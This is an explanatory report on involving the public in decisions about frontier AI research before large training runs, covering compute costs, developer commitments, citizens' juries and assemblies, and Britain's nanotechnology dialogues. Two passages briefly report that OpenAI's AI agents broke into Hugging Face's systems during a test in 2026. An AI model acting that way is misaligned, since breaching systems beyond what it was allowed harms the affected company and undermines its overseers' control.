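# Public deliberation on what frontier AI research should aim at, before large training runs are committed

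## What is decided before a large training run, and what the public could be asked

Public deliberation on frontier AI research brings ordinary citizens into decisions about what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are for. Participants learn about a question, hear opposing views and discuss it before they judge. The practice is still small and mostly experimental. Supporters of early involvement argue that it should happen before a developer commits money, chips and electricity to training a new system, because the choices are still open then. How open they are depends on what the developer has already decided, and outsiders cannot easily tell in what order it makes those decisions.

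### Models, training runs and their cost

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Examples in autumn 2026 were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's text or images to produce an answer. The weights are set by a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months. In pre-training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a team of over 30 contributors, attributes a growing share of recent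 progress to post-training, although more computing power in the initial training still improves models.

Compute is the field's word for the chips, data centres and power used to develop AI, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), chips or megawatts. The research institute Epoch AI, whose dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) covers the industry up to November, finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's estimates to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year, well below the 3.5-fold growth on Epoch's dashboard, and developers publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of the gap is real. In *How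 much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

AI companies spend far more on compute than any one training run costs, because they also run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, according to Epoch AI's (2026) account of who uses the world's AI chips. The cloud and technology groups that build most of the data centres spend even more. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of four of them for 2026 at $720–740 billion: Amazon $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Analysts cited in Business Standard's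 *AI capex boom* (2026) estimate that the four spent $207 billion on AI in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Much of this pays for capacity that other businesses rent, so it is a better measure of the industry's size than of spending on training.

### The commitments in order

A developer's leaders first set a research agenda, which determines which capabilities, safety problems and uses get staff, money and compute. At Anthropic, the founders jointly vote a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) of the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He takes the core of its business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. If the agenda changes at this stage, teams move to other work and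 lose only some months of effort.

Next, researchers run small experiments, training reduced versions of a model and varying one ingredient at a time to estimate how a design would perform at full size. Research managers decide which experiments to run and can stop any of them within the day. Together, though, these experiments account for most research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text that one model generates for training another) and basic research. The final-run share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars, not operations.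 Still, a developer that has yet to approve its large run may already have spent several times the cost of that run on working out what to train. What it learned can't be taken back either, and Denain and Wu point out that rivals pick up ideas from publications, rumours or the news that something is possible.

Investors and the company's board decide on funding. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, and most of it was still in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's share sale could raise as much as $100 billion more, and that Amazon and Google both invest in the company and sell it computing power. Raising money doesn't commit a developer to a particular training run, so it can redirect the money fairly easily. But selling shares brings in shareholders who expect growth, and Anthropic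 warned them in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

With chips and power, reversal becomes expensive. A data centre that draws one gigawatt needs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate, and takes about two years to build. Developers therefore sign for capacity long before they need it, in Anthropic's case 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the deals that the company named in its prospectus and arrives at roughly $782–807 billion between 2026 and 2036, a total that mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates. The terms vary a good deal:

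- Anthropic cannot leave its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, about $161.2 billion in rent, except on default.
- It owes Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.
- It can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027.

Some agreements are also still conditional, so spending could end up lower, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Outside parties have more say over electricity supply than over most other steps, because suppliers must agree to provide it and a data centre needs a grid connection. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, according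 to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

None of these contracts names a model. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chips can be used to train a new system, run experiments or serve customers. A chip order therefore determines how much computing power a developer will have, and roughly when, but not what it will train.

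The company's leadership approves the run itself. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In such a delay, the company loses time and market position more than money, since the chips can do other work in the meantime. Abandoning a run halfway wastes the compute already used, though engineers save copies of the weights at intervals and can resume from the latest one. Even a total loss would be small compared with the chip and power contracts.

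Further training, the post-training described above, is also the company's own decision. It is usually easier to undo, because engineers can return to the pre-trained model and repeat the later stages with different data or rewards. But it can still be a major step. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted that run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. A run of that size needs its own approval, so the steps overlap in practice.

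Release comes last, and it can be partial. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber features of Astra from general users, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also chose the timing. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the US administration that it planned to delay the model. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

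### Four different questions

An invitation to "have a say on AI" could refer to any of four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

- Whether to train at all. For example: on the present evidence about risks and benefits, should this company train a successor to its current model?
- Which aims to pursue. For example: how should a developer divide next year's research compute between automating office work, medical research and methods for keeping AI systems under human control?
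- How fast to go. For example: should the compute in the largest runs go on growing fivefold a year, or should a government set a lower limit for now?
- How the finished model should behave. For example: when a user asks for help in winning an argument about abortion, should the model argue that side, set out both sides or decline?

These questions are easy to confuse. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 concerned the pace of the run. The company did not give up the run, and nothing in its statements suggests that it changed the run's purpose. A person may want research to pursue the same aims at half the speed, or to continue at its present speed with more of the effort going to medicine. People can also agree on how a chatbot should answer political questions but disagree on whether its maker should have built it. The questions of pace and whether to train do overlap, since a delay without an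 end date amounts to a decision not to train.

These questions are also decided at different steps. Developers settle aims mostly in the research agenda and the experiments, and behaviour mostly in further training of a model that already exists. Pace depends heavily on chip and power contracts, though leaders can adjust it a last time when they approve a run. That approval also formally decides whether to train, but by then the developer may have to pay for the chips and power either way. Davies and colleagues, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), ask the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", places where decision-makers can hear and consider the results of public deliberation. For a developer, the right docking point would depend on the question.

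### Polls, consultations and mini-publics

The familiar ways of asking the public require no deliberation. In an opinion poll, a sample of people, often about a thousand, answer fixed questions separately, using what they already know. In an open consultation, an authority or company publishes a question and anyone may reply. The replies come from people and organisations interested enough to write, so they do not show what the wider population thinks.

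A mini-public, by contrast, is a group of lay people chosen by lot to resemble a population, who deliberate on a set question. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD study, describes the usual two-stage method, called a "civic lottery". The organisers first post invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random part of the population. From those who accept, they draw again at random, with quotas so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age and sex. If a fifth of adults are over 65, a panel of 90 reserves 18 seats for them. Quotas correct only for the traits that the organisers record, so people who accept may still be more interested in politics, or more trusting of institutions, than those who don't.

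The table compares the three kinds of mini-public that matter most here with the two simpler methods. The mini-public sizes are Česnulaitytė's averages for processes up to 2020.

| Form | Who answers | Typical size | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample, each person alone | About 1,000 | Percentages for each answer |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to | No set size | Separate submissions, usually with a summary |
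| Citizens' jury | A mini-public | 34 | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | A mini-public | 226 | Individual opinions, and how they changed |
| Citizens' assembly | A mini-public | 90 | Detailed joint recommendations, often with a minority report |

The citizens' jury is the oldest of the three. According to Chwalisz, who also wrote for the OECD study, Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed it in the United States in 1971, and James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the deliberative poll in 1988. A jury usually takes one bounded question and agrees on advice. In Melbourne in 2014, for example, 43 residents made recommendations on the city's ten-year financial plan, a task much like dividing a research budget. Members of a deliberative poll instead give their opinions in a survey, and the organisers report how those opinions changed after discussion. The consensus conference,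 a format related to the jury, has only about 16 members, and organisers have often used it for new technologies.

A citizens' assembly is the most elaborate form, meeting for nearly 19 days on average, though that average comes from only six cases. Members hear from experts, stakeholders and affected groups, and can ask for more witnesses. They weigh the options with the help of trained facilitators and vote on final recommendations. The government then responds. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 100 members, and the government called a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause based on its advice.

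However, a process's name is an unreliable guide to its type. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because of their design. The OECD counts a process only if it lasts at least a day, selects members by lot with quotas, and is commissioned by a public authority. OECD (2023) applies these criteria in a database of more than 700 cases. An exercise that an AI company commissions for itself does not meet the last criterion, however carefully the company selects the members.

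## The argument for involving the public early, and the objections

Upstream engagement means involving the public before researchers have done most of their work and early choices have locked in later ones. The name compares a technology's development to a river, with research near the source and finished products near the mouth. *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) uses a working definition in which the discussion should also come before the technology has caused public controversy. The idea took hold in Britain around 2004, after two long disputes over food.

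### From mad cow disease to nanotechnology

For years, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe to eat despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Genetically modified (GM) foods reached supermarkets at about the same time, before most shoppers knew anything about the technology, and a backlash followed. *Public engagement with science* recounts that experts had lost public trust before, notably over nuclear power. But after BSE and GM, two official inquiries concluded in 2000 that British science policy faced a crisis of trust.

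That diagnosis may have been too broad. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon note that general attitudes to science stayed highly favourable and that people's concerns were about particular issues. According to *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a Soft Machines blog post from the time, 86% of people in a British poll thought science made a good contribution to society.

Scientific institutions had mostly answered public unease with information. A 1985 report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, described promoting public understanding as part of every scientist's professional duty. Critics called the thinking behind this approach the deficit model, which assumes that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so opposition should fall once experts supply the facts. The model fails if people object for other reasons. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis,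 2004) drew on the work of Lancaster University researchers who compared public attitudes to genetic modification and to information technology. The researchers found that policymakers tended to ask only what the risks were. The public also had questions that information about measured risks could not settle: what unanticipated effects there might be, who would take responsibility for them and whether those people deserved trust.

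In their pamphlet for Demos, a London think tank, Wilsdon and Willis accepted that British institutions had begun to replace lectures with dialogue, but thought the dialogue came too late and dealt too narrowly with risk. Their main example was GM Nation?, a government-sponsored national debate held in 2003. An independent evaluation found that the debate had too little money, failed to reach people new to the subject and left too little room for deliberation. Wilsdon and Willis considered its timing an even bigger flaw, because companies had already committed to their research and investments. Ministers also never explained what they would do with the result.

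Wilsdon and Willis wanted the public to ask, much earlier, who owns a technology, who benefits from it and what purposes its developers will pursue with it. These are largely questions about research priorities. For example, a report from the US National Science Foundation listed "brain-to-brain interaction" among the possible payoffs of combining nanotechnology with biology and computing. Wilsdon and Willis asked who had chosen such goals, and what public consultation there had been, when more than a billion people lacked safe water. They also named AI among the fields where faster innovation was raising ethical and social dilemmas.

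In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. The government had requested it partly because it feared another dispute like the one over GM. The working group of 15 included an ethicist, an environmentalist, a consumer advocate and a social scientist, which was unusual for the two academies. The report made 21 recommendations, including a properly funded public dialogue early enough to inform key decisions. The government accepted that recommendation, and several British dialogues on nanotechnology followed. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people from science, industry, campaign groups and government, and found broad support for the inquiry, even among some who had expected it to bury the subject. However, Pidgeon had served on the working group.

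The academies considered nanotechnology upstream because funders had yet to make many of the important investment decisions, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and few people had heard of the field. Frontier AI in autumn 2026 meets almost none of these conditions. Anthropic alone has signed computing deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars, some effects of the technology are already visible, and chatbots are in everyday use. But a future training run may still be upstream, because a developer can order chips long before deciding what to train on them.

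### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty around 1980. While a technology is new, its developers can change it fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories and customers have come to depend on the product, so change is slow and expensive.

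Stirling (2012) explains in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that this hardening happens because innovation proceeds through a series of branching choices, each of which crowds out the alternatives. His examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon add that long lead times, large scale and inflexibility make a technology harder to control. Frontier AI has the long lead times and the scale, but it is more flexible than a reactor because the same chips can train many different models.

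One argument for involving the public early is that, if developers find a technology harder to change every year, public advice can have the most effect at the beginning. Not knowing the technology's effects also matters less for some questions than for others. People can say whether they would prefer more research effort to go to medicine or to office automation without forecasting what a model will do. Where effects do matter, a wider range of people may notice possible problems that specialists overlook, or ask which options would be hard to reverse. A developer can then favour the options it could still undo.

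The same dilemma also counts against early engagement. If experts cannot foresee a technology's effects, lay people probably cannot either, and a panel may spend its time on the wrong ones. A panel on language models in 2019 would probably have discussed fake news. Few of its members, or of the experts advising them, would have raised the possibility of AI agents breaking into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon see the same problem in nanotechnology, where much was still hypothetical and participants had few products or examples to discuss. Early advice can also go out of date. Members may approve an aim without knowing its side effects, and a developer could keep citing their approval after those effects appear. A binding link, meaning a law, contract or promise that obliges the developer to follow or answer the advice, could make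 this worse if it turned an early guess into a lasting commitment.

Supporters therefore recommend asking the public more than once. Wilsdon and Willis suggested bringing participants back as a technology develops, and Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon describe an "ongoing cycle" of dialogue. Developers can also pause to learn more. In the 1970s a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biologist Paul Berg, called for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic experiments until researchers knew more about the risks. The committee could act under uncertainty because researchers could later end the moratorium. But the process was hardly public, since all 11 committee members were male scientists who already worked in the field.

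British embryo research is the most encouraging comparison. Public discussion of its ethics began with an official committee in the 1980s and kept pace with the science. Wilsdon and Willis report a widespread view that this discussion went better than the debate on GM. Early timing may have helped, but embryo research also promised treatments for infertility and disease, while GM foods offered British shoppers few obvious benefits. We therefore can't tell from this comparison alone how much the timing mattered.

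### Three reasons to ask, and where they conflict

In 1990, the political scientist Daniel Fiorino distinguished three kinds of reasons for involving the public, and writers on upstream engagement have used them ever since.

- **Normative:** involving the public is right in itself, because people who will live with a technology have a claim to take part in decisions about it. For example, a public body might ask taxpayers what its research should aim at, whether or not their answers improve the science.
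- **Substantive:** involving the public leads to better decisions. Stirling's examples are damage to the ozone layer, BSE and hormone-disrupting chemicals, where people outside the formal risk assessments noticed the early warnings first.
- **Instrumental:** involving the public helps someone to reach a goal that they already have, usually acceptance. The British government's science strategy of 2004, for instance, favoured early debate so that public scepticism would not hold technologies back later.

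All three reasons support inviting people early and listening to them, but they lead to different judgements of the exercise when the public gives an unwelcome answer. Suppose a citizens' jury hears evidence about a planned AI capability and concludes that nobody needs it. An organiser who wanted a better decision has learned something useful, but one who wanted acceptance has failed, and would have been safer not asking whether anyone needed the capability. On the normative view, the result matters less than whether the process was open and accountable and the jury was free to say no.

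Fairness and good decisions can conflict as well. A small panel with several months to learn may give better advice on a technical question than a large open meeting, but it leaves out nearly everyone the decision affects. Choosing members by lot gives everyone in the pool a chance of being invited, but those who aren't chosen still have no say.

Wilsdon and Willis judged that the government held GM Nation? partly to do the right thing and certainly to be seen doing so, but probably not to make better decisions about GM. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon thought the debate's incompatible objectives compromised it from the outset. They doubted that an organiser can open research to public scrutiny while using the same discussion to shape public opinion.

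In *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis argued mainly that early public engagement would improve science, but they also expected it to reduce later conflict. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon are less hopeful about reducing conflict, because early discussions concern what sort of society people want and may reveal deeper disagreement than a debate about one finished product. This is a reason not to promise developers less conflict. It does little to weaken the other two reasons for involving the public early, because a disagreement that surfaces early can still influence the research.

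### Objections and replies

Joyce Tait, a British scholar of science policy, attacked the idea of involving the public early in the journal *EMBO Reports* in 2009. In a short companion piece, *The governance of science* (2010), she argued that decisions on research could lose their evidence base and begin to follow swings in public opinion, which media campaigns amplify. She gave GM crops as a warning, because many European governments refused to allow them even though she saw no evidence of direct harm to health or the environment from approved varieties and considerable evidence of benefits. Tait called for "rules for engagement" that would set standards for evidence and encourage participants to accommodate other views. She also asked when one group's values may restrict other people's freedom to choose.

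Stirling answers that evidence alone cannot settle such disputes, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Some opponents of GM crops worry about health. Others worry about small farmers' livelihoods, or about companies owning the rights to seeds. A toxicology study addresses only the health concern, and no study can rank the three concerns. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to leave the whole decision to experts, but it does not answer Tait's request for standards. A citizens' jury that hears balanced witnesses for several days comes much closer to meeting those standards than an open consultation does.

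Her point about freedom is harder to answer. If a panel advised against a line of AI research and a developer had to comply, patients who might have benefited would lose out without having had a vote. One answer is Stirling's 2006 recommendation, quoted in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2009), to use public engagement to "open up" the range of possible decisions and leave the choice among them to democratic accountability. In a public research programme, ministers can make that choice and answer to voters for it, but a private developer's leaders answer mainly to shareholders, so this approach is poorly suited to frontier AI.

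Critics also fear that early scrutiny would stop useful inventions. Wilsdon and Willis cite a survey in which scientists named achievements that excessive caution would have prevented, including vaccines and the contraceptive pill. They counter with asbestos, whose dangers were on record by 1898, about a century before the European Union banned it. People picked all these examples after they knew the outcomes, so the examples don't show how often early caution helps or harms.

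Critics also object to the word "upstream" because it suggests that technology flows in one direction, from research to product, on a course nobody can alter. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon instead describe technology and society as shaping each other throughout. *Engaging in innovation*, from IPPR, another British think tank, notes that the government's innovation policy already treated the process as complex and non-linear, involving consumers and businesses as well as scientists. According to the editorial *Scientific Citizenship and good governance*, many scientists thought it illogical for the public to help set research priorities at all. The editorial responds that the boundary between science and its applications has blurred.

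The boundary is especially hard to find in AI. Developers train new models on text from earlier ones and use finished models in further AI research, so a released product is also an input to later research. The case for early engagement still holds despite this objection if "early" means before a particular choice rather than before the whole technology. But it then requires a discussion before each important choice, and a single assembly at the start would not be enough.

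One objection is that public views may be worth little when people have barely heard of the subject. The nanotechnology inquiry faced this problem, and its methods influenced the answers it got. In its survey, the minority who could define nanotechnology were fairly positive about it. In its two workshops, where people learned more, responses were mixed. Participants welcomed the benefits but worried about long-term risks and about who would control the technology. Wilsdon and Willis reply that most people have no ready-made opinion on a new technology and form one by encountering it, which is a reason to let them deliberate before asking for their views. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon also give more weight to the workshops. Whether lay people can handle detailed technical choices is a separate question, which NASA tested in 2014 using two possible asteroid missions.

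The less people know beforehand, however, the more they depend on what the organisers tell them. Organisers choose the participants, the briefing material, the witnesses and, above all, the question. A panel that must answer "Is it safe?" has no reason to consider whether anyone needs the technology. A developer could likewise ask how to make its next model safe and so avoid asking whether to train it. Mayeur, Howard and Van Hoof (2025), in *A citizen-centred approach to public engagement*, find that experts and policymakers in health technology generally design engagement to suit their own agendas, which limits citizens' influence upstream.

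Participants can do some of the framing themselves by choosing witnesses or rewriting the question. *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* describes a jury that chose one of its topics, young people and exclusion, while funders and organisers framed the other, nanotechnology. But somebody has to issue the first invitation and say what it is about, so organisers cannot remove framing altogether. Stirling proposes reporting several possible pathways, with the values and assumptions behind each, instead of one agreed verdict. Readers can then see how the advice depends on the framing. However, a company can also pick the pathway it already preferred and still claim public support.

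Some critics see early engagement as just a way to win consent. One academic told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that it could be used to manipulate people, because organisers could tell them they had already had their say. Corporate Watch, a British group that investigates companies, argues that upstream engagement helps the economically and politically powerful to monitor and manage other people's views. In 2010, two members of the panel steering a British government agency's dialogue on GM food resigned, alleging that the agency was using the process for public relations (Macilwain, 2010, *Talking the talk*, *Nature*). One of them was Brian Wynne, a sociologist whose work had inspired much of *See-through Science*.

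Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon describe a subtler version of the same problem. Officials who once blamed opposition on a lack of knowledge may now blame it on a lack of engagement. In both cases they treat an objection as a fault in the public or the communication, never as a possible reason to change the technology. Wilsdon and Willis tried to guard against this by asking governments to explain in advance how they would use the results. Outsiders can then compare what the organiser promised with what it did. An organiser that makes this promise may still not listen, but a refusal to make it is a useful warning.

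### Responsible innovation

Much of this criticism concerns what happens before and after a public event. In *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) made public involvement one of four continuing duties for researchers and their funders. They developed the framework partly through a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. At a checkpoint called a stage gate, an independent panel advised the project's public funders on whether an experiment should proceed, and the funders decided. The table explains the four duties, with invented examples for an AI developer.

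| Dimension | What researchers and funders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Consider what might happen, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict it | Staff describe several ways in which people might use or misuse a planned model |
| Reflexivity | Examine their own assumptions, motives and commitments | Leaders explain why they rank one capability above another, and whom that ranking benefits |
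| Inclusion | Bring in the public and affected groups | A mini-public discusses next year's research priorities |
| Responsiveness | Change direction or pace in the light of what they learn | The developer moves compute to another project or postpones a run |

Stilgoe and colleagues present the dimensions as parts of one whole, and the earlier cases show why. Berg's committee anticipated risks but included nobody from outside the field. GM Nation? included the public, but the government had not set up a clear way to respond. Reflexivity matters most for framing, because organisers who have not examined their own assumptions are likely to build them into the question. Responsiveness is the hardest dimension for outsiders to supply. The "docking points" that Davies and colleagues proposed for AI governance are one attempt to do so.

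Stilgoe and colleagues intended their framework for Britain's research councils, which fund academic science with public money, although they argue that it applies more generally. A council can attach conditions to a grant. An AI developer that pays for its own research has no such funder, so its leaders can ignore all four dimensions unless a government, investor or customer objects.

Wilsdon and Willis met this difficulty in 2004, citing interviews with managers at 12 innovative companies, which tended to consult the public long after the key business decisions, if at all. Several equated engagement with public relations. Soft Machines called the near-absence of industry from the nanotechnology debate perhaps the pamphlet's most telling point. Wilsdon and Willis hoped that companies would open up out of self-interest, because outsiders can supply useful ideas and because the GM company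 Monsanto had shown how much a public backlash can hurt a business. A company with those motives has good reason to consult people about a product they might refuse to buy, but much less reason to consult them about research it expects to be profitable whatever they think.

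## British nanotechnology research, 2005 to 2008

A public research funder has more reason than a company to consult people early, because it spends taxpayers' money and regularly has to choose between fields. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder of nanotechnology, asked members of the public to compare six medical uses of the technology before deciding which to support. It then offered £15 million for research on the two they ranked highest. Several earlier British dialogues had discussed nanotechnology, but none was tied to a funding decision.

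### Dialogues without a decision

NanoJury UK met in Halifax, in the north of England, in the summer of 2005. Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre and the campaign group Greenpeace UK sponsored it. According to *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, a history by the physicist Richard Jones on his blog Soft Machines, the jurors met on eight evenings and heard six witnesses from academic science, industry and campaign groups. They discussed many possible uses of nanotechnology.

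Lancaster University and the think tank Demos ran a second project at about the same time. *Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006) describes the project's five focus groups in London and Manchester, each of which met twice. In November 2005, 12 of the participants spent a day with 12 nanotechnology researchers at the Natural History Museum in London. By the organisers' account, the lay participants left feeling empowered and the scientists were grateful for the chance to think about the social side of their work. One scientist said that the public's concerns were "the same things I worry about when I'm not being a scientist". The meeting shows that scientists and lay people can discuss such questions, but it is weak evidence that anyone's research priorities changed.

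The government funded the next attempt, the Nanodialogues, to test whether early engagement was useful, according to the Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*. Demos led four exercises in 2006 and 2007, each with a different partner. The Environment Agency's exercise was about a plan to clean polluted groundwater with nanoparticles, and another was about nanotechnology inside a large corporation. The exercise most relevant to research funding took place in Swindon in May and June 2006, with EPSRC and the council that funds biological research. Ecsite, the European network of science centres, says it was about how the public could help shape research agendas. The two councils later issued a joint response, which Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, lists among the project's documents. EPSRC had therefore discussed the public's role in research priorities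 two years before the healthcare dialogue, but as a general question rather than as a choice it was about to make.

The Nanotechnology Engagement Group reviewed these and similar exercises in its final report, *Democratic Technologies* (2007). According to Soft Machines' summary of the findings, people were excited about uses in renewable energy and medicine and valued the new jobs, but were uneasy about toxic particles and about who controls new technology. Participants in the Royal Society's two workshops had said much the same in 2004.

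The results disappointed some readers, who found them generic. Generic advice does not help a funder choose between two good research proposals. Part of the problem was the breadth of the subject. "Nanotechnology" covers both water treatment and cancer drugs, and people can say little about the two together except that they hope for benefits and worry about risks. Jones also blames the organisers, who were sometimes unclear about the purpose of an exercise, and the sponsoring bodies, which may have lacked both the staff and the procedures to use its results.

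### The healthcare dialogue

EPSRC's opportunity came with a "grand challenge", its name for a large programme that brings several disciplines together to meet a social need. The council planned to invite grant applications on nanotechnology in medicine and healthcare. That field was too wide for the money available, so the council needed to narrow it to one or two areas.

Experts would ordinarily have done this alone. EPSRC had a Strategic Advisory Team of about a dozen nanotechnology specialists from universities and industry. EPSRC also consulted academics, doctors and representatives of the pharmaceutical and healthcare industries, partly through an open "Town Meeting". This time its Societal Issues Panel, a committee that advised on the social and ethical aspects of its research, supported adding a public dialogue to the consultation. The six areas for the public to compare came from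 the expert consultation.

The research company BMRB ran the dialogue in the spring of 2008. It recruited demographically balanced groups of 22 people in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, about 88 in all, and each group met twice. Participants received written material approved by an expert steering committee, and scientists and social scientists attended to answer questions. EPSRC staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious. The four groups were small mini-publics in this report's terms, although they met for much less time than a citizens' assembly.

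The table lists the six areas. The published accounts give the top two and the least popular, but not the exact order of the other three.

| Area | What it would involve | Public response | In the 2008 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | Devices that detect a disease in its first stages | Ranked first | Yes |
| Targeted drug delivery | Particles that carry a drug to where the body needs it | Ranked second | Yes |
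| Control of pathogens | Surfaces that kill bacteria or viruses | Lower priority | No |
| Regenerative medicine | Materials that help the body to repair tissue | Lower priority | No |
| Drug discovery | Nanotechnology as a tool for developing new medicines | Lower priority | No |
| Theranostics | A single device that diagnoses a condition and treats it automatically | Greatest misgivings | No |

Participants liked something about every area, but distinguished between the areas mainly by how much control each would leave to the patient. They welcomed early diagnosis because it would let them change how they lived, and targeted delivery because drugs for serious diseases might have fewer side effects. Theranostics troubled them because the device would sit inside the patient, measure chemical levels and adjust the treatment without anyone's approval. In *Nanotech research funding halted by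 a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008), Jones said that scientists were really excited by the idea, but that people thought it gave "too much control to a gadget".

Participants were also lukewarm about drug discovery because they thought it would mainly benefit drug companies. They did not object to business taking part in research, but they wanted public spending to produce public value. One man in London asked, "Well what about the patient", according to the dialogue's report, which Doubleday and Teubner (2012) quote in *Public Dialogue Review*. The groups were not hostile to new technology. *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), a column on Soft Machines that Jones first published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, quotes the report's finding that too much care could leave the field "stagnating and losing impetus".

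The ranking has limits as advice. Participants could judge what kind of medicine they wanted, but not whether a line of research was likely to work or how much it would cost. Doubleday and Teubner make the same point about ranking exercises generally, and report that some members of a later forum on environmental research found the task too difficult. The groups also preferred research that would bring benefits in the short to medium term. Patients can reasonably want this, but a council that supports basic science may have good reason to discount that preference.

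Council staff interviewed for the dialogue's evaluation valued the reasons behind the ranking more than the ranking itself. A low rank for theranostics is only a reason to leave it out. Knowing that people feared a loss of control can also help researchers design a more acceptable device, for example one that shows its reading and waits for the patient to approve each dose. One physical scientist said in the evaluation that they had hardly considered the patient's view before and would now try to include it in their research.

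### From the ranking to the grants

EPSRC published the call in June 2008. Corbyn's *Special deliveries get smaller* (2008) reports that the council offered £15 million for about eight to ten three-year projects in healthcare diagnostics or the targeted delivery of treatments. It set aside about £15 million more to continue the two to four most promising projects in a second stage. Applicants had to work with clinicians or other users, and the council asked them to consider how they might involve the public in any ethical and social issues raised by their research.

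In August, the magazine *Times Higher Education* described the decision as a halt to research caused by public opposition. Within a week, EPSRC objected in *Hang on a nanosecond!* (Blackwell, 2008) that it had not closed any field, still accepted proposals in all areas of nanotechnology within its remit, and would judge them on their quality. Theranostics researchers had therefore lost the chance to apply to one call but could still apply elsewhere in the council. In Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*, Jones added that the dialogue had not changed the total funding available. The magazine's editor replied there that the article had made clear the decision concerned a single programme.

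The call was also a small part of the council's spending. EPSRC's *Annual report and accounts 2008–2009* (2009) puts its investment that year at over £700 million. Spread over three years, the call's £15 million comes to less than 1% of that a year. Researchers had proposed the topics of 68% of the grants the council funded that year, so most of its spending did not begin with a themed call.

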